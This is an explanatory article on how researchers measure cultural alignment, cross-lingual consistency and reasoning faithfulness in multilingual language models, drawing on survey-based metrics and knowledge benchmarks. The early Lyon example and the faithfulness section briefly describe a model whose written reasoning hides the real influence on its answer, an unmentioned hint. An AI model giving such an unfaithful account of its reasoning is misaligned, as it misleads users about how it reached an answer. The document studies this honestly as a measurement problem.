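# Measuring cultural alignment, cross-lingual stability and reasoning faithfulness in multilingual language models

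## What is being measured, and the terms the measures use

A multilingual language model is a computer program that takes in and produces text in many languages. People ask these models about law, health and daily life, and social scientists use them to label texts and imitate survey respondents. To assess how well a model serves speakers of different languages, researchers measure its cultural alignment, cross-lingual stability and reasoning faithfulness.

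A woman in Lyon asks a model in French for the legal drinking age, which is 18 in France and 21 in the United States. The model gives the American answer, 21. She then tells it where she lives and asks again in English and in French. It answers 21 in English and 18 in French. Only the language differed between these two requests, so the language caused the difference in the answers. Finally, she mentions that a friend told her the age was 18, and the model replies that French law forbids sales to minors and that the age is therefore 18. This answer is correct, but if the model would have repeated any number the friend supplied, the legal argument did not produce it, and the model has given her a false account of how it reached the answer.

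Any of these failures can occur without the others. A model that gives her 21 in both languages is stable but wrong in both. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 44 such questions, including ones about the emergency phone number and the name of the first president. None of the questions specifies a country, so the model has to supply one.

*Cultural alignment* is how well a model's outputs reflect the values, knowledge or norms of a given population. *Cross-lingual stability* is how little a model's answers and performance change when only the language of the input changes. *Reasoning faithfulness* is how well a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) combined all three in a single evaluation protocol.

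*Cross-lingual consistency* is the part of stability that concerns whether a model gives the same answer to the same question in two or more languages, item by item. Equal scores do not guarantee it. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* that a model can score 60 percent in each of two languages while failing on entirely different questions, and that a model that repeats the same wrong answer in both is consistent but has zero accuracy. Consistency can also be assessed when a question has no right answer. In their example, the prompt identifies the user as British, and the model answers a literary question with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish.

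### Unequal training text

Developers train a language model to estimate the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In *The Multilingual Mind*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2025) attribute these models' fluency to this task, which requires prediction but does not directly require logical inference. To write, the trained model repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and recomputes the probabilities. The model normally uses the same parameters for all its languages, so patterns learned from English text can appear in a French answer.

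The amount of text differs enormously between languages. *MrBERT* (2026) describes a family of multilingual encoders, which turn text into numerical representations and do not chat. Of their 6.1 trillion training tokens, about 4.1 trillion are English, 524 billion are Spanish and 0.6 billion are Irish, or more than six thousand English tokens for each Irish one. Developers can reduce this imbalance by sampling languages with little text more often than their share of the data. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of models for Southeast Asia, this adjustment reduced English from the 94.3 percent of web text it would have made up under proportional sampling to 89.7 percent, a figure chosen to match Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

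A language's *resource level* is the amount of text available in it for training. The cutoff for "low" is a matter of judgement. Resck and colleagues set it at 1 percent of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. In the early 2026 edition they used, Spanish held 4.47 percent, Indonesian 1.01 and Persian 0.88, but they still placed Indonesian in the lower group because its share is closer to Persian's than to Spanish's. A language can have a small share of the training data and still have enough text. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) adds English while keeping the amount of text in other languages fixed, which lowers their share. It concludes, for a small model, that the extra English does not interfere with languages that have enough text of their own.

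After this first stage, developers tune the model on example requests and replies, which is called instruction tuning. Zaghouani, relying on work from 2024, describes instruction-tuning data sets as almost entirely English too.

The imbalance can affect what a model assumes as well as how well it writes. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish fluency, which is producing well-formed text in a language, from localisation, which is basing the answer on the circumstances of the people who speak it. A model may give Indonesia's emergency number when the question names Indonesia, but the American one when the question is in Indonesian and names no country. Testing whether a model can produce a fact is therefore different from testing which fact it gives by default.

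The prompt, the text that the user or researcher supplies, can signal a culture openly by naming a country or including a *persona*, a stated identity such as the user's nationality. Otherwise the only signal is the *prompt language*, the language the question is written in. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these as separate conditions. "Explicit" localisation uses an English prompt that includes the cultural context, and "implicit" localisation uses a prompt in the local language without that context.

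The language of a prompt is a weak signal of where the user is. Mor-Lan and colleagues note that French is an official language of 29 countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Researchers still rely on language because every prompt has one, and few prompts describe the user's health system or beliefs.

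### Chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Users can get one by asking the model to work step by step, and developers now train many models to write one without being asked. The practice spread because it improved accuracy on arithmetic and logic problems.

A chain is text that the model generates token by token before it generates the answer, with both the question and the chain as input. The chain can therefore affect the answer, so it might help explain it. But the answer may also follow directly from some feature of the question (the friend's remark, in the Lyon case), with the chain contributing nothing. Readers can't tell which happened from the chain's fluency, because a sound legal argument for 18 reads the same in both cases.

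### Items, answers and distributions

The questions in a test are called items. *Parallel items* are the same questions translated into several languages. *Native items* are questions written in a language by people from the culture concerned, without translation.

Parallel items let researchers compare languages question by question. Resck and colleagues built theirs from BLEnD, an existing collection of everyday-knowledge questions. They matched its English multiple-choice questions to translations in seven other languages, removed references to particular countries and translated the options. However, translated items can keep the original answer key. Bui and colleagues cite two test sets that extend a Spanish medical licensing exam to four languages and treat the Spanish physicians' answers as correct in every version. Native items, such as questions from each country's own medical exams,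 avoid this problem, but they are not paired across languages, so a lower score in one language may only mean that its exam was harder. Mor-Lan and colleagues combined the approaches by having annotators translate the questions into 12 languages, then record separate answers for each of 49 countries and regions.

Whichever items researchers choose, they have to convert the model's answers into data. There are two basic ways to do this for a multiple-choice question.

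One method uses *option probabilities*. Before the model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token, including the letters A, B, C and D. The researcher takes the letter with the highest probability as the answer, or keeps the probabilities of all the options. This takes little compute, since one pass through the model gives every option's probability, but it requires access to those probabilities, which commercial providers often restrict to the few most likely tokens.

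The other method uses *sampled text*: the model writes a reply, and a person or a second program assigns it to one of the options. The two methods can give different answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, explain that a model tuned for conversation may open with "Sure" or decline to answer, and then the probability of the letter C as the first token has little to do with the reply a user would see. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight procedures, including intermediate ones such as fixing the opening words of the reply and restricting the model to valid options, and they treat the choice of procedure as a variable that changes the results. Option probabilities measured after a chain of thought apply only to that chain, and a new chain may lead to different ones.

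A single answer is seldom enough for questions of opinion. If 40 percent of a population agree with a statement and 60 percent disagree, researchers are interested in the *response distribution*, the share of answers that falls on each option. A model's option probabilities give this distribution directly. With sampled text, the researcher estimates it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the true chance of "agree" is 40 percent, thirty independent draws will typically miss it by about nine percentage points, and a thousand draws by less than two. The result also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less probable token. At a temperature of zero, the draws are nearly identical and almost the whole distribution falls on one option, even when another option was almost as probable.

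A researcher can also ask the model to state the percentages directly, but this is a different task from producing answers in those proportions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) show in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that a model can correctly report a coin's stated bias and still fail to produce heads and tails in that proportion.

How to compute the spread of answers is more settled than what it means. In a population, the spread reflects different people with different views, whereas a model's answers all come from one system. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) acknowledges that researchers commonly read the spread of a model's answers as the model's uncertainty. A match between the two distributions is therefore a similarity between different kinds of things, though it may still be useful to someone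 who wants to know what range of answers users will get.

### From a concept to a number

None of the three properties can be observed directly, so researchers have to turn each concept into a procedure that yields a number. This is called *operationalisation*. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science that divides this work into levels. For cultural alignment, the background concept would be everything people may mean when they call an answer culturally fitting. The systematised concept would be an explicit definition, such as the similarity between a model's answers and those of a country's adults on questions about family and religion. The instrument would be the full procedure, made up of the questions, their wording, the method for interpreting the answers and the rule for computing a distance. The measurement would be the resulting number.

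The scheme separates objections to the definition of culture from objections to the instrument used to measure it. Better sampling will not satisfy someone who thinks family and religion are too narrow a basis for culture, because that objection is to the definition. Someone who accepts the definition may still object to the instrument because they distrust option probabilities.

*Reliability* is whether repeating a measurement would give the same score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) defines it as the stability of scores over time when a test is repeated. For language models, this naturally extends to repeating the test with newly sampled responses, reordered answer options, or slightly reworded questions.

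*Validity*, in full *construct validity*, is whether a number measures the concept it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality also cannot be checked directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for language models as the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon being tested.

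A model that always picks option A in every language will have a perfectly repeatable score and full cross-lingual agreement, but neither figure measures how it handles the questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) accordingly treats reliable benchmarks as a means to an end. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a subtler problem in their own material. The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 to the Indonesian question may know the local rule or may be defaulting to the American one.

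A concept like culture has no answer key, so researchers need several kinds of evidence that a measure of it is valid. They can check whether the items cover the whole concept, whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same concept, whether its scores reflect something else, such as general fluency, and whether those scores predict behaviour in real use. Wallach and colleagues add that such evidence holds only for the context in which it was gathered. An instrument that works in English for American respondents needs to be validated again before it is used in Arabic.

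### Three disagreements

Researchers disagree over what counts as culture. Some define it as values and score a model by how closely its answers match the distribution of a population's responses to large surveys. Others define it as knowledge and conduct, and test whether a model can name local dishes, apply local law, or choose manners that suit the occasion. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so calling it "culturally aligned" means little without specifying which kind was used.

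A second dispute is over whether the correct answer to a question should depend on the language it is asked in. On the *consistency stance*, it should not, and any difference between languages is an error. On the *adaptation stance*, some answers should differ with the language or the cultural setting. Bui and colleagues found both positions in research on medical questions, and observe that researchers who hold one rarely engage with those who hold the other. Each stance suits some questions, since a drug works the same way everywhere but screening guidelines vary by country. Ghosh and colleagues list both consistency and cultural contextualisation among the requirements of multilingual reasoning, but the two conflict whenever a faithfully translated question has a different local answer. The dispute is narrower when the prompt specifies the user's persona. Resck and colleagues accept that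 adaptation is often desirable, but in that case they count an answer that changes with the language as a failure to follow instructions.

Researchers also disagree about what makes written reasoning faithful. Some test *reliance*, how far the answer depends on the written chain of thought, by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Others test *disclosure*, whether the chain mentions an influence known to have changed the answer. The two tests can give different results, because a model may follow its written steps exactly even though a hint it doesn't mention shaped them. In the Lyon case, an experimenter testing reliance would corrupt the sentence about French law and see whether the answer stays at 18. An experimenter testing disclosure would leave the chain alone, change the friend's figure to 21 and, if the answer changes to 21, check whether the chain mentions the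 friend.

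## Cultural alignment as agreement with a population's survey answers

People in the same country disagree about religion, work and family, so no single answer can represent a country's values. Countries differ in how many people hold each view. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) gives the example of abortion, which some Danes oppose but is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. Researchers who define culture as values therefore compare a model's answers with the full distribution of responses from a representative survey.

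Comparing only the most common answers can hide large differences between a model and a population. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model built by Anthropic whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. Among survey respondents, 41.2 percent of Americans, 48.67 percent of Turks and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. A comparison of the most common answers alone would probably have matched the model with Americans, even though the model gave almost no probability to an answer that two in five of them chose.

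Some researchers use only the most common answer to each question. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) reduces each country to a list of its majority choices and measures the distance between that list and the model's choices. This method gives a country split 51 to 49 the same target as a unanimous one, and a model can score 100 out of 100 without giving a single minority answer. With the full distribution, the minority counts in proportion to its size, and researchers do not have to decide for themselves what Danes or Egyptians believe.

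### The surveys

Most of this work relies on the World Values Survey, which has run seven waves of interviews since 1981. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) counts 66 countries and regions in the latest wave, each with more than 1,000 respondents. The survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of a country's population speaks as a first language. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) counts 259 questions in it, but few studies use them all. Liu and colleagues kept 144, and other researchers have kept far fewer, so two World Values Survey scores may be based on different questions.

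The European Social Survey has run roughly every two years since 2002, more often than the World Values Survey, but it covers little outside Europe. It is separate from the European Values Study. Rystrøm and colleagues use a joint file of European Values Study and World Values Survey data that covers 92 countries.

The Values Survey Module comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede and has 24 questions, four for each of six dimensions. One dimension is power distance, which is how far people accept that power is unequal, and another is individualism. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, give the scoring rule:

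D = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

Each Q is the average answer to one question, Hofstede supplies the weights λ, and C is a constant that shifts the scores into a convenient range. Rystrøm and colleagues object that the formula was calibrated on people, so anyone who applies it to a model assumes that the model's answers relate to one another as people's do. The constant is also a problem because it cancels out when researchers compare two countries, but not when they compare a model's score with a published country score.

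The rule also uses averages, so a population split evenly between options 1 and 5 has the same average as one in which everyone picks option 3. Studies built on Hofstede's module therefore don't test whether a model reproduces the disagreement within a population.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose a question has four ordered options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the population's answers split 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. Model A's answers split 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, and model B's split 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4. Both models choose "strongly agree" 30 percentage points less often than the population does. Model A gives those answers to "agree" and model B gives them to "strongly disagree", which most people would call the worse mistake.

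*Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares the two distributions option by option. With p for the population's shares and q for the model's,

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For model A this is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.25 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Zaghouani's protocol sets its pass mark at 0.1 nats. Model B also scores 0.25, because the formula ignores the order of the options and the same two shares are wrong by the same amounts.

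The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the model's distribution first, D(Q‖P), both models score 0.33. The order matters much more when a model never picks an option that people do pick. For a model C that always answers "strongly agree", putting the population first gives a sum containing 0.1 ln(0.1/0), which is infinite. With the model first, the options it never picks drop out of the sum, and the result is only 0.36. Putting the population first therefore penalises a model for omitting minority views, which suits someone who cares about the whole distribution, but one infinite score makes the average over questions infinite too.

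Such zeros are common. A model that picks an option 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of never picking it in ten draws. Researchers can assign a small probability to each empty option, but the score then depends on the amount they choose. Model C's divergence is 0.46 nats if they give each of its three empty options 0.01, and 1.13 nats if they give each 0.001.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q)/2, and averaging the two results:

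JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the result is always finite, and it is the same whichever distribution comes first. Durmus and colleagues take the square root, known as the Jensen-Shannon distance, subtract it from 1 and average over all the questions. With base-2 logarithms the distance runs from 0 to 1, and models A and B both have a distance of 0.32, which gives a similarity of 0.68. With natural logarithms the same answers would have a similarity of 0.74, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the base. The order of the options still does not affect the score.

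*Earth mover's distance*, also called Wasserstein distance, does use the order of the answer options. To turn one distribution into another, probability has to move between options, and the distance is the smallest possible total of the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. Model A's answers need 0.3 moved by one step, a distance of 0.3, while Model B's need 0.3 moved by three steps, a distance of 0.9. Following Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 work on American opinion, Liu and colleagues divide the distance by its largest possible value, the number of options minus one, and subtract the result from 1.

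This measure treats all steps as equal, so moving from "agree" to "disagree" counts the same as moving from "strongly agree" to "agree". It also works only for questions whose options have an order. For other questions, researchers can use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and is 0.3 for both A and B.

The table adds a model D that ignores the question and spreads its answers evenly.

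| Model's answers | KL, population first (nats) | KL, model first (nats) | Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | Earth mover's distance | Normalised alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| B: 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C: 1, 0, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| D: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

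Model C never expresses a minority view. It ranks last by Kullback-Leibler divergence when the population's distribution is the first argument, but it beats model B by earth mover's distance. Model D reaches a normalised alignment of 0.70 without any information about the population, so a published score of 0.8 or 0.9 needs to be reported with a baseline.

Rystrøm and colleagues instead use a *correlation of value scores*. For each topic, they compute the share of people in favour (the value polarity score) and the share of the model's answers in favour, then correlate the two shares across topics. If "strongly agree" and "agree" both count as in favour, the population in the example scores 0.8, model A 0.8 and model B 0.5, so model A shows no error. The correlation is also unaffected by the overall level of support, so a model that understates support by 20 points on every topic would still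 correlate perfectly.

### Whose answers models give by default

Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, with answers broken down by country. They measured the probability that a single model, trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans, assigned to each answer option. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

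In 2024, Tao, Viberg, Baker and Kizilcec got a similar result with a different instrument, the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The map uses ten survey questions to place each country on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all five GPT models Tao et al. tested fell close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeats the 2024 study's method, in which the models answer each question with only a number or a category and are instructed not to explain it.

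Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5, on the World Values Survey. They had each model state percentages for the answer options and scored the percentages by normalised earth mover's distance. GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was not especially close to China. It scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar.

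The study also included the average of human answers across countries as a baseline. For most countries, this average matched the population's answers better than DeepSeek-R1 did. A model can therefore score around 0.8 for a country and still be a worse guide to its opinions than the average across countries.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), the most recent of these studies, placed Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the cultural map and compared them with 40 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Here too, guessing the centre of the map would have been closer, since the average country is 0.40 units from it.

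### Naming the country

Most of that error disappears when the prompt names the country. In Daryani and colleagues' study, the average distance fell to between 0.15 units for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. The error varied more by country than by model, from an average of 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. The five countries placed least accurately included Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression.

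Older models did much worse on Hofstede's questions. Sukiennik and colleagues asked ten models, among them GPT-4o, Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of the 20 corresponding languages, three times per combination. The profiles clustered near the middle of every dimension, whatever the country. India had the smallest raw difference from its published scores, but only because India is close to the global average.

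To correct for this, they divide a country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from the country, and call the result the deviation ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the model is closer to the country than the global average is. The United States had a ratio of 1.99 and Germany 1.13, while Japan, India and Spain were barely above 1. The other 15 countries were below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh, so models playing an average citizen of those countries were further from them than the global average was. (Sukiennik and colleagues' text describes the numerator as the model's distance from the global average, but their formula uses the country's distance, which also fits their explanation of India.) Models from both American and Chinese developers matched the United States better than they matched China.

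The 2026 models beat the central guess, which most of these results do not. This is weak evidence of progress because the studies also differ in their questions, countries and scoring. Tao and colleagues had already found that, with the later GPT versions they tested, naming a nationality improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

A model's answers can become more similar to a population's on average while individual answers still reflect an exaggerated stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would answer, its overall answers became most similar to those of Russians. But on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent and "acceptable" 0.5 percent, while about 31 percent of Russians surveyed called it unacceptable and 42.1 percent acceptable. The model's explanation referred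 to traditional family values and Orthodox morality.

The phrasing of the request also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt: the user says they are from there, asks the model to answer as if it came from there, or asks it to predict how someone from there would answer. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 combinations of language and country, and measured how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to the survey responses than a plain question in English did.

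GPT-5.4's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.007 when the user named their country, by 0.031 when the model was given a persona and by 0.073 when it was asked to predict the population's answers. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while Claude gained 0.018 or 0.019 with each phrasing. The gains were largest on religion. Questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult, and Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the survey than its answers to the unmodified English questions.

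Wedgwood and colleagues scored single answers, which limits how close a model can come to the population. In the worked example, even the best single answer, "strongly agree", is 0.2 from the population on the normalised scale because respondents disagree with each other. The reported distances of 0.27 to 0.35 therefore include human disagreement as well as model error. Taking the difference between two prompts removes some of this problem, but the score still gives no credit for predicting how opinion divides.

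### Changing only the language

Rystrøm and colleagues rely on the prompt language alone because they consider it the more realistic cue. The evidence is divided on whether this works. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become more similar to those of people who speak these languages. Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no change (between −0.034 and +0.012).

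Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report that switching to the country's language improved alignment in over 82 percent of 240 cases. They used only countries where the World Values Survey had interviewed people in a single language, and took the questions from the survey's own translations. They also gave the models five examples of how to state a distribution. The difference in results may come from these choices or from the models.

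The disagreement shrinks when effect sizes are compared. Averaged over Liu and colleagues' eight models, switching from English to Chinese raised the score for China from 0.812 to 0.837, and switching to German raised Germany's from 0.841 to 0.861. An English prompt with a national persona did about as well, at 0.836 for China and 0.861 for Germany. For GPT-5, their newest model, the persona raised China's score to 0.895, and also prompting in Chinese raised it only to 0.898. For Germany, adding German to the persona brought no measurable gain. The prompt's language seems to give a weak hint about the country, which helps strong models less once the prompt names the country.

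Sukiennik and colleagues' results on language are mixed as well. Across all 20 countries, the American models did better in English and Chinese than in the other languages, while the Chinese models did slightly better in the others.

### Language ability and alignment

If models learn a culture's values from text in its language, a model that handles Danish better should give answers closer to Danes' survey answers. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with three sizes of Google's Gemma and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

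They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down what those people said, because models asked survey questions directly tend to agree with whatever is proposed. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined reply as for, against or neither, and the share in favour was the model's value polarity score. They collected 300 responses for each model and language, of which 111 to 299 were usable. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between these scores and the survey's.

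They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, a model that estimates shared trends while allowing each language model its own starting level:

alignment = starting level of the model + β₁ × self-consistency + β₂ × language ability + error

Self-consistency is how well a model's scores agree when it gets the same topics again. Language ability is the model's average score on standard benchmarks in the language, and β₂ has a separate value for each combination of developer and language.

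For Gemma, β₂ was positive in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, it was positive in English (0.11), indistinguishable from zero in Portuguese and Danish, and negative in Dutch (−0.19), meaning that models with better Dutch tended to match Dutch values less closely. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability helps up to a threshold, beyond which other parts of training matter more. That would fit the pattern, but each slope is based on only three models, and the two families differ in many ways besides ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also one of the models tested and judged all the replies, including its own.

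They also tested for American bias by checking whether a model's answers in a language were closer to American values than to those of the countries where people speak that language. Five of the six models leaned American in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. More capable models did not consistently lean less American.

Self-consistency had by far the clearest effect on alignment, with a coefficient of 0.62, so part of what looks like poor alignment is instability in the models' answers. The highest alignment any model reached was about 0.4, whereas most pairs of countries in the survey correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. This comparison is rough because the country scores come from large samples, while the model scores come from a noisy set of imagined respondents.

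### What a close match would establish

Durmus and colleagues concede that averaging within a country hides its internal differences, and that it is unclear what a model should do when a country's people disagree. Matching the distributions one question at a time also doesn't test whether the model reproduces the correlations between answers. Suppose half of a population is religious and opposes divorce, while the other half is secular and accepts it. A model whose simulated respondents are half religious and half opposed to divorce, with no connection between the two, would score perfectly on both questions, even though half of its respondents would hold a combination of views that nobody in the population holds.

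Survey answers also go out of date. Daryani and colleagues found that when the prompt gave no year, the past wave that best matched a model's answers about a country was on average 4.5 years older than the latest survey for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude. Naming the year of the latest survey did not bring the answers closer to it. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, models that were told the year of each survey reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the change. The last wave began in 2017, so a model that disagrees with it might occasionally be right about current values.

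The hardest question is whether a model should match a population's survey answers at all. GlobalOpinionQA includes the statement that men make better business executives than women. In a country where half the respondents agree, a model could match the distribution by agreeing with the statement half the time, or by telling every user that half the country agrees. Sampling a model's own answers measures the first behaviour. Asking it to state percentages or predict a respondent's answer measures the second, and these methods produce the best scores on recent models. Those scores show that a model can predict much of what people in a country tell interviewers, but it may still express quite different values when a user from that country asks for advice.

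## Cultural alignment as local knowledge and fitting behaviour

A model may accurately predict how many Japanese adults call tradition important and still recommend the wrong envelope for a funeral. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical shopping assistant that suggests a condolence envelope with a chō-musubi knot, which suits occasions people expect to recur, when convention calls for a musubi-kiri knot. Questions about values would not reveal this mistake, because it concerns a custom rather than an opinion.

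Researchers who define culture as knowledge and conduct test a model's knowledge of a place and whether its text fits the setting. They also point out that users rarely ask a model to rate statements on a survey scale. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) called survey-style prompts artificial and built their own test from social media posts.

### Everyday facts

People know what snacks children in their country eat, but they seldom write this down in the sources that models learn from. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee et al., 2024) tests this kind of knowledge in 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. Native speakers from each place wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers dropped questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates, and inserted each country's name in turn. Five people from each place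 then gave up to three short answers to every question.

A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any answer from these annotators. A country's score is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over a plain prompt and one that gives the model a local persona. Accepting any annotator's answer allows for disagreement within a country, where on average only 3.16 of the five annotators gave the most common answer. However, it also gives an answer from one annotator as much weight as an answer from all five, and the five sometimes came from the same locality.

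The 2024 models averaged 79.22 percent on questions about the United States in English, 69.08 percent on Spain in Spanish, 50.78 percent on Iran in Persian and 12.18 percent on Ethiopia in Amharic. These figures reflect both knowledge of a country and ability in its language. Comparing the two Koreas better isolates knowledge of the country because both sets of questions are in Korean, and GPT-4 still scored 31.63 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea.

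Myung and colleagues also had people review a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers, and the reviewers classed 48 percent of those about Ethiopia as stereotypes. For West Java, GPT-4 kept answering food questions with seblak, a famous local dish, whether or not it suited the question.

### Facts from local sources

Chen and colleagues wanted questions that a model could not answer by translating what it had learned from English text. Their annotators searched native-language encyclopedias, legal databases, newspapers and forums for facts with a single short answer that does not change over time. The resulting test, MSQA, has 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, on history, beliefs, social norms, language and cultural products. They tested 21 models on the questions, five times each.

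Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, although it was also one of the models tested. Human checkers agreed with 98 percent of its decisions on a sample of 600 answers, and they agreed just as often when it marked its own answers.

The main score, F, combines the share of all questions a model gets right (CO) with the share it gets right among those it attempts (CGA):

F = 2 × CO × CGA / (CO + CGA)

Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.5 percent of the questions right, got 21.7 percent wrong and gave no definite answer to the other 38.8 percent. It was right on 64.5 percent of its attempts, and its F is 49.0. GPT-5.2 got more questions right, 44.5 percent, but it attempted nearly all of them and got 51.4 percent wrong, so its F is lower, at 45.4.

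| Model | All questions | English | Chinese | French | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 79.7 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 66.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 68.9 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro-H | 44.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

Chen and colleagues interpret these results as a *locality effect*, in which models do best on the cultures that their training data probably covers best. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, trails GPT-5.5 by 11 points overall but leads it by 11 points in Chinese. Of the 84 French questions, a small model trained with a focus on French answered 11 correctly (13.1 percent), and a general multilingual model of the same size answered 3 (3.6 percent). These counts are small, and the two models differ in more than their training text.

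Because these are native items, comparisons across a row of the table are less reliable than comparisons down a column. Chen and colleagues note that the Thai set is easier than most and the Japanese set harder. Gemini did best in French, even though English has far more training text. Either the French questions are easier or the amount of text matters less than the locality effect suggests. Claude Opus 4.7's very low scores in Chinese and Thai may also reflect its tendency to decline to answer, which it did far more often than any other model.

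### Confidence, repetition and search

A model that lacks local knowledge would do less harm if it warned the user. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and n is the total. If a model reports 95 percent confidence in every answer and gets 40 percent right, its error is 55 points. Most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time even when they reported more than 90 percent confidence. The error was 68.2 points for Qwen3-Next and 34.1 for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues call the latter reasonable, but a user could hardly rely on a confidence that is off by a third of the scale.

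Gemini's error of 39.1 is puzzling. If it got 67.9 percent right, as in the main test, even complete confidence in every answer would produce an error of only about 32 points. Its accuracy may have dropped when it also had to state its confidence. The figures cover only cultural questions, so models may be just as overconfident about other subjects.

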